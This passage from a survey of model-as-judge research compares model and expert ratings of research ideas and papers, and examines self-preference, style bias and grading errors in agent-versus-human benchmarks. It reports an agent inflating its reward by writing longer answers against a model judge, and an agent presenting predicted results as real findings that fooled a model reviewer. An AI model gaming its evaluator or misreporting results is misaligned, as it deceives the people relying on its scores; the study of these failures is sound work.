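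The scientists' own preferences account for some of the disagreement. They rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. A judge can't predict this effect without access to what the scientist originally proposed. Giving the judges the scientist's own hypotheses helped in most settings, but did not significantly help the judge that searched the literature.

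The ratings reflected more than noise or personal taste, since a small model could learn patterns in them that the much larger untrained judges had missed. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on some of the ratings and tested it on pairs it had not seen. In biology, it matched the scientists on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability of being true.

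Bao and colleagues point out that these results exceed the 61.0% agreement between conference reviewers. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged complete papers by other people, while the scientists judged short hypotheses about their own work.

### IdeaScientist and the case for a reasonable proxy

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that looks for research ideas by borrowing methods from other fields. To check their model judges, the researchers had two experts score 50 proposals from nine systems. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56. The best three of the five model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, and the researchers conclude that model judges are "a reasonable proxy for expert assessment".

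Comparing the judges with the average of two experts' scores makes them look better than they are, as it did in *The AI Scientist*. By the estimate used there, a third expert's scores would have a correlation of about 0.63 with that average. All three judges had slightly lower correlations. With only 50 proposals, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.56 runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.73, so the judges could be as good as a third expert or clearly worse.

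The judges agreed with each other more than they agreed with people. Each judge's scores had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of the other four. Averaging four judges explains some of this, but the judges may also miss the same things, as the models in *APRES* may have. Liu and colleagues nevertheless give this agreement as one of two reasons for choosing Qwen3.6-27B as their main judge. The other is that the model showed almost no self-preference.

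Qwen3.6-27B also provided the rewards used to train IdeaScientist, and later scored the trained version at 74.6 points and the untrained version at 73.5. Two people who compared the proposals without knowing which system wrote them preferred the trained version more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their preference for the trained version over competing systems was statistically significant in every case except DeepScientist. The human results therefore support IdeaScientist's lead over most of its competitors, but not the claim that training improved its ideas.

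The judge's definition of novelty also affects the scores. The trained version of IdeaScientist scored 14.0 points higher than DeepScientist, its closest rival on the same underlying model. About 9.3 of those points come from a single yes-or-no question about whether the proposal adapts a mechanism from a different problem setting and explains why it should transfer. IdeaScientist was designed to produce such proposals. An original idea that borrowed nothing from another setting would fail the question.

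A judge that does well at pairwise comparison of ideas on a fixed test set may still be easy to exploit when a system trains against it. In one of the project's experiments, the researchers rewarded an agent when the judge preferred parts of its idea to the corresponding parts of a human reference. The agent wrote longer and more elaborate answers, its reward rose to about 0.83, and training then collapsed repeatedly. Scoring ideas against a fixed rubric kept the reward stable at around 0.66.

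### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The results look further apart than they are because some are percentages of pairs and others are correlations. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of $r$ means that the two graders put this share of pairs in the same order:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to 61% of pairs, and 0.56 to 69%. The table uses this conversion for the last two studies, so their percentages are approximate.

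| Study | What the experts judged | Judge with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Ideas by researchers and a model | up to 53% | 56% |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Ideas by 24 AI systems | 60% to 73% | 57% (doubtful) |
| Bao and colleagues | Hypotheses, mostly in biology and medicine | up to 61% | 61% (conference reviews) |
| Liu and colleagues | Machine-learning proposals by nine systems | 67% to 70% (best three) | 69% |

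The choice of ideas could explain some of the remaining differences, because graders agree more easily about ideas that vary a lot in quality. Suppose a judge and an expert each score an idea's true quality plus their own random error, and the errors have the same standard deviation as the quality. Their scores will have a correlation of 0.5. If the standard deviation of quality is half as large in the next batch of ideas, the correlation falls to 0.2, even though the graders' errors are no larger. Proposals from many systems, some of them weak, are likely to vary more than five hypotheses about the same question from fairly capable models.

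The gold labels differ too. Liu and colleagues averaged two experts' ratings, which removes some noise, while Bao and colleagues compared model judges with individual scientists, who may use a nine-point scale in different ways. In Ideation Arena, experts only choose between two proposals, so a generous expert and a harsh one can give the same vote.

The judges also differed in age and ability. The three that did poorly at matching scientists' ratings date from 2025, while Liu and colleagues' judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models are probably better judges of ideas, but we can't tell from these studies how much better, because each used different ideas.

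Most of the disagreement is about what counts as good enough. Liu and colleagues call their judges a reasonable proxy because the judges agreed with experts about as often as two experts agreed with each other. Chen, Zhao and colleagues call theirs unreliable at a similar level of agreement because the judges still contradict experts on more than a quarter of the pairs. Both descriptions are defensible. A judge that is right about two pairs in three can roughly sort a large batch of ideas, or detect a big difference between two systems over hundreds of comparisons, but it is a poor basis for choosing one idea over another.

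A larger limitation for comparing agents with people is that the judges in all three recent studies graded only model-written ideas. High agreement with experts would therefore not show that a judge treats a researcher's idea and an agent's idea alike.

### Agent proposals against published papers

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, did put agents' ideas next to human work, with people as the graders. Agents running six different models read the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote research proposals. Eleven experienced reviewers then assessed 96 of these proposals and 96 papers from 2026, without being told which were which. Each document appeared as a title, an abstract and a summary in a standard format, and received two reviews. The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100:

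| Measure | 2026 papers | Agent proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| Reviews calling the document AI-generated | 39% | 86% |

One weak model, Llama 4 Scout, accounts for part of the overall gap. Its proposals averaged 22.5, and without them the agents' average rises to 41.8. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals came close to the papers, at 46.9, and beat them on soundness, presentation and contribution. Each model had only 16 proposals in the sample, so its exact score is uncertain.

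The reviewers were nominally blind to the source, but they identified most of the proposals as AI-generated. They may have marked those documents down for that reason, or they may have guessed that a document was AI-generated because it was weak. The averages can't separate the two explanations. The standard summaries gave every document the same layout, but the reviewers also saw the original abstracts, which had not gone through the kind of rewriting that Si and colleagues used. Reviewers also suspected that many of the papers were AI-generated, and they were probably right in some cases, because Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some 2026 papers were written with help from models.

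A finished paper has several advantages over a proposal. Its authors have tried the idea, fixed what didn't work and often dropped other ideas that failed. They could also read work that came out in 2026, which the agents could not. The summaries left out results, but a paper's abstract usually reports them, so a reviewer estimating the chance of success may have read that the method worked. This could account for much of the 20-point gap in expected success, the largest in the table.

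The study shows that reviewers find agents' proposals, as written, less promising than the research people complete and release. It can't show that agents have worse ideas than researchers do at the same stage, which would require proposals from researchers who hadn't yet run any experiments, including proposals they later abandoned. Si and colleagues' first study compared ideas at that stage and found the model's ideas more novel, so the two results don't contradict each other.

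Research proposals have no answer key, and published papers are also a poor substitute for one. Zhong and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check whether a proposal shared its problem, motivation, approach or research plan with a 2026 paper. On 40 test pairs, its decisions matched the majority of three human annotators 70% to 88% of the time, depending on the question. Llama 4 Scout's proposals came closest to published papers by this measure, but reviewers rated them lowest. A proposal can anticipate a real paper's problem and motivation without containing a workable plan, and a good idea that nobody has pursued yet would match no published paper.

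## Whether model graders favour model-written work

A model judge may score an agent's work above a researcher's because the agent's work is better. The score could also come from self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own text, or text by similar models, above equally good text by others. The judge might instead favour a style that most models share, or it might reward length and polish, which an agent can add very easily.

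Each explanation for why a model judge prefers an agent's work predicts something different. If the cause is self-preference, a judge from another developer should not show the same preference. If the cause is a shared style, most model judges should prefer the agent's work while expert readers don't, and a researcher's paper should score higher after a model has reworded it. If the cause is length or polish, longer or more polished work should score higher whoever wrote it. If the agent's work really is better, experts who don't know its source should prefer it too.

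### Measuring self-preference

In the best-known early study, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported that language models rated their own news summaries higher than others, and that this tendency correlated with their ability to recognise their own text.

A judge's preference for its own answers doesn't prove bias, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore controls for quality by subtracting the rate at which gold judgments favour the same answers. If a judge picks its own answer in 70% of pairs and the gold judgments favour it in 60%, its self-preference is ten percentage points. The gold judgments come from other models, so the measure would miss any bias those models share with the judge.

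Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this method still overstates self-preference. The harmful cases are those in which a judge picks its own answer although the other one is better. But a model that has just failed a question may also be bad at recognising a good answer to it, so some of its votes for itself may be guesses. As a control, the researchers replace the judge's worse answer with another model's worse answer to the same question. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

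$$P(\text{judge picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's worse answer})$$

On a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 70B picked its own wrong answers with an average probability of 46.8%, compared with 39.5% for other models' wrong answers. The difference is a self-preference of 7.3 percentage points.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the tests from four earlier papers, with 37,448 comparisons, and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. (The abstract contradicts this in how it uses the complementary figure, 89.6%, but the detailed results support 10.4%.) For the news summaries, the effect reversed. When their own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still chose it about half the time, but they chose other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more often. Some larger models kept a clear self-preference. On the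 multiple-choice questions, it was 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

A test with more recent judges supports the same conclusion. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges scored selections that they or other models had made. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap in favour of its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated those selections highly. The researchers found no self-preference on any dimension after they accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad.

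These results provide little evidence about how judges treat human work. The control answers in the Roytburg test also came from models, so the subtraction removes any general preference for model-written text. A judge could therefore have almost no self-preference and still favour agents over researchers.

### Similar models and familiar text

A judge can also favour models related to it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models compare answers from the same four families to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers. The table shows how much support each family's answers received, where 50% would be an even split. The third column follows from the other published figures:

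| Family | Support from its own family's judge | That judge's support for other families | Support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Comparing the second column with the last one holds the answers fixed and changes only the judge. By this measure, the bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing the second column with the third makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge look neutral, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. The bias did not shrink when the researchers took account of which answers human annotators preferred.

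Much of this bias may come from familiar wording. On average, the judges assigned words in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned words in other answers. Controlling for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues present this as a correlation and did not test human text. If predictable wording raises scores, human writing could be at a disadvantage with every model judge, because it is probably less predictable to a model than another model's writing is.

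Model graders can favour their own work even when they score it against a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on requirements that a program can verify. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed requirement when the output was their own. For example, if a judge wrongly passed 20% of failed requirements in other submissions and 30% in its own, then a submission of its own that failed 60% of the rubric would gain six extra points. On a medical benchmark with more subjective requirements, self-preference changed models' scores by up to ten points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

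The risk of favouritism is greatest when the agent and the judge run on the same model. Replica's judge runs on GPT-5.5 and graded GPT-5.5's attempts. Any bias towards its own model would have made Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5 look smaller than it was.

### Generated papers against human papers

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, compared whole papers written by humans and by a model. They collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had a research agent write a paper from the keywords of each one. DeepSeek models powered both the agent and the reviewing program. The program simulates three reviewers, who score the paper, read replies from simulated authors and score it again. A simulated area chair adds a seventh score, and the program accepts the paper if the average is at least 6.

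In an earlier check on 100 human-written papers, half of them accepted by ICLR, this program matched the conference's decision 73.7% of the time. The test was easier than real reviewing because it left out papers with middling scores.

The reviewer preferred the generated paper in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%, and the rest were ties. It accepted 78% of the generated papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores, 6.21 and 5.94, were only 0.28 points apart, but they were so close to the acceptance threshold that a small difference changed many decisions.

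Li and colleagues then had 13 annotators compare the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the generated paper. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing who or what had written the papers. All 13 had studied computer science at graduate level or above, seven had reviewed papers before, and three were co-authors of the study. The annotators preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 comparisons (56.7%) and the generated one in 10 (33.3%).

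The study shows that people didn't share the model's preference for the generated paper, which it had favoured in all 15 pairs. It doesn't show that the human papers were better, because a split of 17 to 10 could easily arise if people had no preference. The researchers had also put the human papers at a disadvantage by removing their figures and appendices to make the two kinds harder to tell apart. However, the model's errors should be largest in the most lopsided pairs, so people might have disagreed with it less often across all 100 pairs.

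Li and colleagues had the agent predict results instead of running the experiments, which would have taken too long, and the agent wrote up its predictions as findings. A reviewer that reads only the paper can't easily tell a predicted number from a measured one. An agent can also predict cleaner and more favourable results than a real experiment would give. Some of the 66% may therefore reflect the reviewer's failure to detect unsupported results, and an agent that had to report its real failures might well have scored lower.

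Self-preference seems unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers repeated the reviews for three of the topics with other models, and each gave the generated papers a higher average score. The gap was 0.18 points for ChatGPT-4o, 0.26 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If self-preference were the main cause, DeepSeek-R1 should have had the largest gap.

### Style, length and polish

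A preference for longer papers can't explain the result either, because the generated papers were about 17% shorter than the human ones. In Ideation Arena, though, model judges chose the longer research proposal slightly more often than experts did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in only three of four judges, so each judge needs to be checked for it separately.

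The generated papers also had shorter sentences, a more varied vocabulary and fewer subordinate clauses. Across all 200 papers, these features correlated with higher scores, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the reviewer prefers the style of model-written text. This evidence is weak because the correlations pool the two groups. The generated papers had these features and scored higher, so the features would correlate with the scores even if the reviewer rewarded only the invented results.

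In a better test, Li and colleagues had a model polish the wording of human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. With 40% of the text polished, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the score gap between generated and human papers.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that changes in wording altered model reviews even when the research content stayed the same. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that automatic rewriting tends to raise scores from model reviewers, including newer ones, and makes papers more alike in style.

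Some of the gain from polish is legitimate, because clear writing is part of a good paper and conference review forms include a score for presentation. The gain becomes a problem when someone treats the overall score as a measure of research ability. Agents polish all their text by default, while researchers in a human baseline may not have the time or permission to polish theirs with a model.

Revision has a similar effect. When Li and colleagues had a model revise the rejected papers in response to the reviews, scores rose by 0.30 points for generated papers and 0.36 for human-written ones. After two rounds, the reviewer had accepted every generated paper. But people who checked the revised generated papers found improvement on fewer than half of the problems that rewriting could have fixed.

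Li and colleagues also report that the reviewer undervalues human papers about critical topics such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks. Human papers with more negative keywords in their abstracts scored lower, while generated papers with more of them scored higher, perhaps because they presented the same topics more positively. But the keyword list is crude and includes ordinary technical words such as "gap", "sparsity" and "challenging". About 5% of the human papers never passed, even after five revisions, and critical topics were common among the low scorers. Real ICLR reviewers gave these papers only about 5 out of 10, and the conference accepted just one, so the model's low scores may have been roughly right.

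### Papers and reviews written with model help

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for favouritism in real peer review. The three Cornell University researchers analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and counted a paper or review as model-assisted if the share was above 15%. People were still responsible for the research and the ratings. The table shows average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

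| | Review without model help | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without model help | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Model-assisted reviews were kinder to both groups, but more so to model-assisted papers. The researchers measured the extra kindness with a regression:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 (P \times R) + \text{research area} + \text{error}$$

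Here $Y$ is the rating, $P$ is 1 for a model-assisted paper, and $R$ is 1 for a model-assisted review; both are 0 otherwise. An assisted review adds $\beta_2$ points to an ordinary paper's rating and $\beta_2 + \beta_3$ points to an assisted paper's. The extra leniency toward assisted papers is therefore $\beta_3$, estimated at 0.376 points (95% interval 0.221 to 0.532).

The regression controls for research area but still compares different papers, so assisted papers with assisted reviews might have been better than assisted papers without them. Sharma, Joachims and Dean therefore compared ratings within each of the 10,945 papers that had received both assisted and unassisted reviews. Ratings in assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher for assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for other papers. The extra leniency toward assisted papers fell to 0.096 points (p = 0.058).

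General leniency toward weak papers can account for the rest. Using one human review as a rough measure of each paper's quality, the researchers found that assisted reviews rated the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other human reviews did, and rated better papers about the same. By the study's counts, about 52% of the assisted papers were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of the others. If reviewers add 0.45 points to every weak paper, whether or not it was assisted, assisted papers gain 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23 points on average and the others gain 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.13. The difference is about 0.1, roughly what the researchers observed.

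When the researchers repeated the within-paper comparison of ratings at each level of quality, none of the differences was statistically significant. They conclude that differences in quality explain the apparent favouritism. This is probably right, but the study can't rule out a smaller effect. The sample split by quality contained only 333 assisted papers, and separate regressions still found significant extra leniency toward papers of middling quality. For accepted papers alone, the estimate was 0.134 points, with an interval from −0.120 to 0.387, which includes the original estimate of 0.376.

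### Rating compression in fully model-written reviews

The reviews in that analysis came from people who could ignore or correct a model's suggestions. To see how a model rates papers on its own, Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o review 540 of the ICLR 2025 papers, using a prompt adapted from the automated reviewer in *The AI Scientist*. GPT-4o's ratings were 2.248 points above human ratings for assisted papers and 1.623 points above them for the others, so it was 0.625 points more lenient towards assisted papers.

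Rating compression can produce such a gap without any favouritism. GPT-4o rated almost every paper 6 or 7, regardless of how human reviewers rated it. A grader that gave every paper the same rating would seem more generous to whichever group people rated lower. In the ICLR data, human reviewers rated assisted papers 0.97 points lower, so a constant rating would create 0.97 points of apparent extra leniency. GPT-4o's extra leniency was well below that, at 0.625 points. Among accepted papers, where quality varies less, the extra leniency was close to zero at all three conferences.

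Compressed scores can still hide a real difference in quality, as they did between posters and orals. If experts would give an agent's papers an average of 4 and researchers' papers an average of 6, GPT-4o might give them 6.2 and 6.6, shrinking the gap from 2 points to 0.4 without any bias toward the agent.

The direction and size of the error depend on the model and its instructions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "suitable for publication" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, against 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. GPT-4o became harsh when Sharma, Joachims and Dean had it act as area chair and decide from the human reviews, accepting 19.1% of papers while the real area chairs accepted 46.5%.

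Newer model reviewers may inflate the scores of weak papers less. In tests by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers about the same ratings as human reviewers did.

### What the two studies can answer

LLM-REVal tests whether a model reviewer prefers agent-written papers to human-written ones, and whether human readers agree. This is close to what we need to know when a model judge compares agents with researchers. Its evidence is limited because the agent-written papers differed from the human ones in several ways at once, including their style and their invented results, and because the human check was very small.

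The Cornell study covers far more papers and has several human ratings for most of them, so it can control for quality much better. But it tests only whether reviewers score model-assisted papers higher than other papers of similar quality. Even its test with GPT-4o used papers that people had written with some help from a model. A reviewer could score these fairly and still overrate papers written entirely by an agent.

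The two results are compatible. Compression explains why weak papers score closer to good ones, but it can't by itself make a reviewer prefer the weaker paper two-thirds of the time. If the generated papers in LLM-REVal were no better than the human ones, something else must have raised their scores. The polishing experiment makes shared style a likely cause, and the invented results are just as plausible. Repeating the study with an agent that runs its experiments would help separate these two causes, especially if experts graded a random sample of the pairs.

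### Names and prestige

Model graders also respond to who the authors appear to be. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 ICLR papers and changed only the details about the author. All nine favoured papers attributed to highly ranked universities. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a rejected paper got a better rating under the higher-ranked university in 26.9% of comparisons and a worse one in 7.6%, and the rest were ties. The models also tended to rate papers higher when the author was senior or had a long publication record.

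In *Prestige over merit* (2026), Howell, Wang and colleagues found that adding an author's name and affiliation to otherwise identical papers lowered the rate at which GPT-4o-mini recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. A comparison between agents and human researchers could therefore favour the researchers if only their papers carry names. Removing the names may not be enough when the human papers are already public. Before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini could identify who had written six of the ten papers.

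## Whether grading errors differ between agent and human submissions

A judge that favours model-written work would wrongly pass more of the rubric requirements that agents failed to meet, or wrongly fail more of those that human researchers met. How much this changes the comparison between agents and humans depends on how often each error occurs in each group and on how much of the rubric the submissions actually satisfy.

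### How errors on single requirements change a gap

Suppose that a submission truly meets a share $p$ of its requirements. The judge wrongly passes a share $a$ of the unmet ones (the false-pass rate) and wrongly fails a share $b$ of the met ones (the false-fail rate). The submission gets credit for the met requirements that the judge passes, $p(1-b)$, and for the unmet ones that it passes by mistake, $(1-p)a$. Its expected score is therefore:

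$$S = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + p(1-a-b)$$

If both groups have the same error rates, the first $a$ cancels when we subtract the agents' score from the humans':

$$S_H - S_A = (p_H - p_A)(1-a-b)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 10%, a true gap of ten points appears as eight. Error rates that are the same for agents and humans shrink the gap but can't reverse it unless $a$ and $b$ add up to more than 1, which would make the judge worse than random guessing.

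Unequal rates can do much more damage. In the invented example below, researchers truly meet 50% of the requirements and agents 40%. The judge wrongly fails 10% of met requirements in both groups and wrongly passes 10% of the researchers' unmet ones. Only the agents' false-pass rate changes from row to row:

| False-pass rate for agents | Agents' score | Researchers' score | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
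| 5% | 39% | 50% | Researchers lead by 11 points |
| 10% | 42% | 50% | Researchers lead by 8 points |
| 23.3% | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| 30% | 54% | 50% | Agents lead by 4 points |

In the last row, the judge grades requirements correctly 90% of the time for researchers and 78% of the time for agents. Its overall accuracy is 84%, about the same as SimpleJudge's in JudgeEval, but it ranks the wrong group higher.

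How much each kind of error changes the score depends on $p$, the share of requirements that submissions meet. Raising the false-pass rate by one point adds $1-p$ points to the score, while raising the false-fail rate by one point removes $p$ points. On a hard benchmark where submissions meet a fifth of the requirements, a change in the false-pass rate moves the score four times as much as the same change in the false-fail rate.

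### PaperBench's human baseline

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working toward one, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. They screened participants by CV and a technical test. Participants worked part-time over four weeks and logged their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. One of these ended at 24 hours, which left three papers for the main comparison. On those, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

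o1 was ahead at first but gained little after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. If the judge made errors at the same rates for both, this crossing point is right, because the group that truly met more requirements would also have had the higher expected score at every stage. If the judge was more lenient towards o1, the humans really overtook it earlier.

JudgeEval gives a rough idea of the error rates. SimpleJudge's recall was 0.83, which implies that it wrongly failed about 17% of the met requirements. Its accuracy was also 0.83, so it must have wrongly passed about 17% of the unmet ones. Rearranging the formula gives the true share for each group:

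$$p = \frac{S - a}{1 - a - b}$$

The corrected score is (0.414 − 0.17)/0.66, or about 37%, for the humans and (0.266 − 0.17)/0.66, or about 14.5%, for o1. On these assumptions, the judge's errors reduced the humans' apparent lead from 22 percentage points to 15.

However, a false-pass rate of 17% can't apply to every submission. The score is a weighted average of $1-b$ and $a$, so it can't fall below the false-pass rate unless the judge is worse than guessing. When o3-mini was the agent, its submissions averaged 2.6%, so the judge wrongly passed at most about 2.6% of their unmet requirements. The judge can easily tell that a requirement is unmet when the submission contains nothing relevant to it. The submissions in JudgeEval, some of which started from the original authors' code, probably gave the judge more chances to make mistakes.

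The table shows how the true gap depends on the false-pass rates, with the false-fail rate fixed at 17% for both groups:

| False-pass rate, o1 | False-pass rate, humans | True share, o1 | True share, humans | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 17% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 22.4 points |
| 5% | 5% | 27.7% | 46.7% | 19.0 points |
| 5% | 17% | 27.7% | 37.0% | 9.3 points |
| 17% | 5% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 32.1 points |

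The third row seems at least as plausible as the first. Across all 20 papers, o1 passed none of the result requirements, so the grader can't have wrongly passed it on any of them. The human attempts were more complete and may have contained more work that looked right but wasn't. In that case, the measured gap of 15 points exaggerates the humans' lead.

Grading error is unlikely to explain the whole 14.8-point gap between the humans' score and o1's. Suppose that both truly met 20% of the requirements and had the same false-fail rate. The false-pass rate would then have to be 18.5 points higher for the humans to produce the gap (0.148/0.8, since 80% of the requirements were unmet). With a false-fail rate of 17%, the judge would have wrongly passed 31% of the humans' unmet requirements and 12.5% of o1's. If the false-pass rates were equal instead, the false-fail rates would have to differ by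 74 points, which is implausible.

So the humans probably did better than o1, though the size of their lead is uncertain. Grading errors could much more easily produce a smaller gap. If both groups actually met 20% of the requirements, a 2.5-point difference in the grader's false-pass rates for the two groups would create a two-point lead.

### Weights and errors that occur together

The formula treats all requirements as equally important, but PaperBench gives them different weights. The formula still works if $p$, $a$ and $b$ are weighted shares. However, JudgeEval's accuracy counts each leaf requirement once, so a few errors on heavily weighted requirements could distort the replication score while barely affecting the accuracy.

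Errors can also depend on each other. If the judge misunderstands one central file, it may wrongly pass ten requirements that rely on it. This dependence doesn't change the expected score if the error rates stay the same, but it makes a single submission's score less predictable.

An average PaperBench rubric has 416 leaf requirements. If they had equal weights and the judge made independent errors on 17% of them, the standard deviation of the score due to grading error would be:

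$$\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{416}} = 0.018$$

If grading errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 1.8 percentage points. If they came in blocks of ten, there would be only about 42 independent chances for error, and the standard deviation would be 5.8 points. Real errors probably come in blocks of many sizes, so the true figure could well lie between these two.

### Taking the best of three attempts

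This unpredictability matters because Starace and colleagues kept the best of three human attempts but averaged o1's repeated runs. Choosing the highest score favours attempts that the judge happened to overrate. If three attempts are equally good and the judge's errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. With the standard deviations above, that adds 1.6 to 4.9 points to the human baseline. Using more papers doesn't remove this bias, because each paper's best attempt is chosen the same way.

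PaperBench's procedure should produce less bias than this, provided that the choice after the first week relied on the judge's scores. The judge's grades for the same work vary somewhat, but it graded the surviving attempts again at later stages, so a lucky early grade would not raise the final score. An overly high grade would persist if something in the attempt itself caused it, such as a convincing description of code that didn't work, because the participant kept building on the same code.

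Choosing the best attempt also selects better work. Suppose the true quality of attempts has a standard deviation of ten points and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of five. The best of three attempts would then score about 9.5 points above average, with 7.6 points due to better work and 1.9 due to grading error. If the same held for PaperBench, an average attempt by these researchers would have scored about 32%, only five points more than o1. Most of that adjustment would come from defining the baseline as the researchers' best work instead of their average work, and little from grading error.

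### Human submissions written with AI help

The participants could use AI assistants, so a model may have written part of the code in the human submissions. If the judge is more lenient towards model-written code, the humans would also have benefited.

Let $m$ be the share of the humans' unmet requirements for which a model wrote the relevant code. If the judge's false-pass rate is $a_M$ for model-written code and $a_P$ for code written by people, the difference between agents and humans is:

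$$a_A - a_H = a_M - \left[m\,a_M + (1-m)\,a_P\right] = (1-m)(a_M - a_P)$$

If a model wrote half of the code in the human submissions, the two groups differ only half as much as model-written and human-written code do. AI help therefore makes the comparison less vulnerable to this bias. It also makes the bias harder to detect, because a judge could treat the two groups almost alike and still be unfair to a researcher who wrote everything by hand.

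### Marking physics essays and plots

Measuring whether model judges' error rates differ between AI and human work requires experts and the judges to grade the same submissions from both groups. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) did this with physics coursework in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 55 scripts, some written by people and the rest by AI systems. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words. Five human markers also marked all the scripts, without knowing who had written each one.

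The human markers gave human and AI work almost the same average mark, 66.2 and 66.4 respectively. The models gave AI work lower marks than human work in nearly every test. Without a mark scheme, their combined mark (the average of the five models) was also 5.4 marks further from the human mark on AI scripts than on human ones. The models' average over all the essays was then 52.4, about 14 marks below the human markers' average, so giving AI work even lower marks made their error larger.

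Yeadon and colleagues correctly point out that favouritism towards familiar text would produce the opposite result, but the human marks are a poor reference. The rank correlation between pairs of human markers averaged 0.054, and a measure of how much of the variation in marks reflected a shared view of the scripts was only 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Either the scripts were all about equally good, or the markers couldn't tell which were better. If the markers couldn't tell, the AI scripts may have been worse and the models right to mark them down.

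The study also covered 1,400 plots from 100 programming assignments. The models ranked this work much as people did, with correlations above 0.83, and their errors were smaller on AI work. But the human markers gave the AI assignments an average of 40.7 out of 70, compared with 64.3 for the students', so the difference in quality could explain the difference in errors. The models also gave less spread-out marks than the human markers and overrated the weakest plots. This would tend to make the AI work look closer in quality to the students' than it was.

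Another part of the study suggests how a judge's instructions might affect the two groups differently. The five models marked 1,151 short physics answers, first without the official solution and then with it. Without the solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers gave zero. This fell to 2 answers when the models had the solution. The opposite error, where all five gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct, rose from 9 cases to 12.

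The second change is small enough to be chance, but the reference solution could plausibly have caused it. A reference helps a judge catch a wrong number, but it can also lead the judge to reject a correct answer that looks different. If researchers use valid but unexpected methods more often than agents do, giving the judge a reference would raise the false-fail rate more for researchers than for agents. The experiment couldn't test this because GPT-3.5 wrote all 1,151 answers.

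### Grading German law exams

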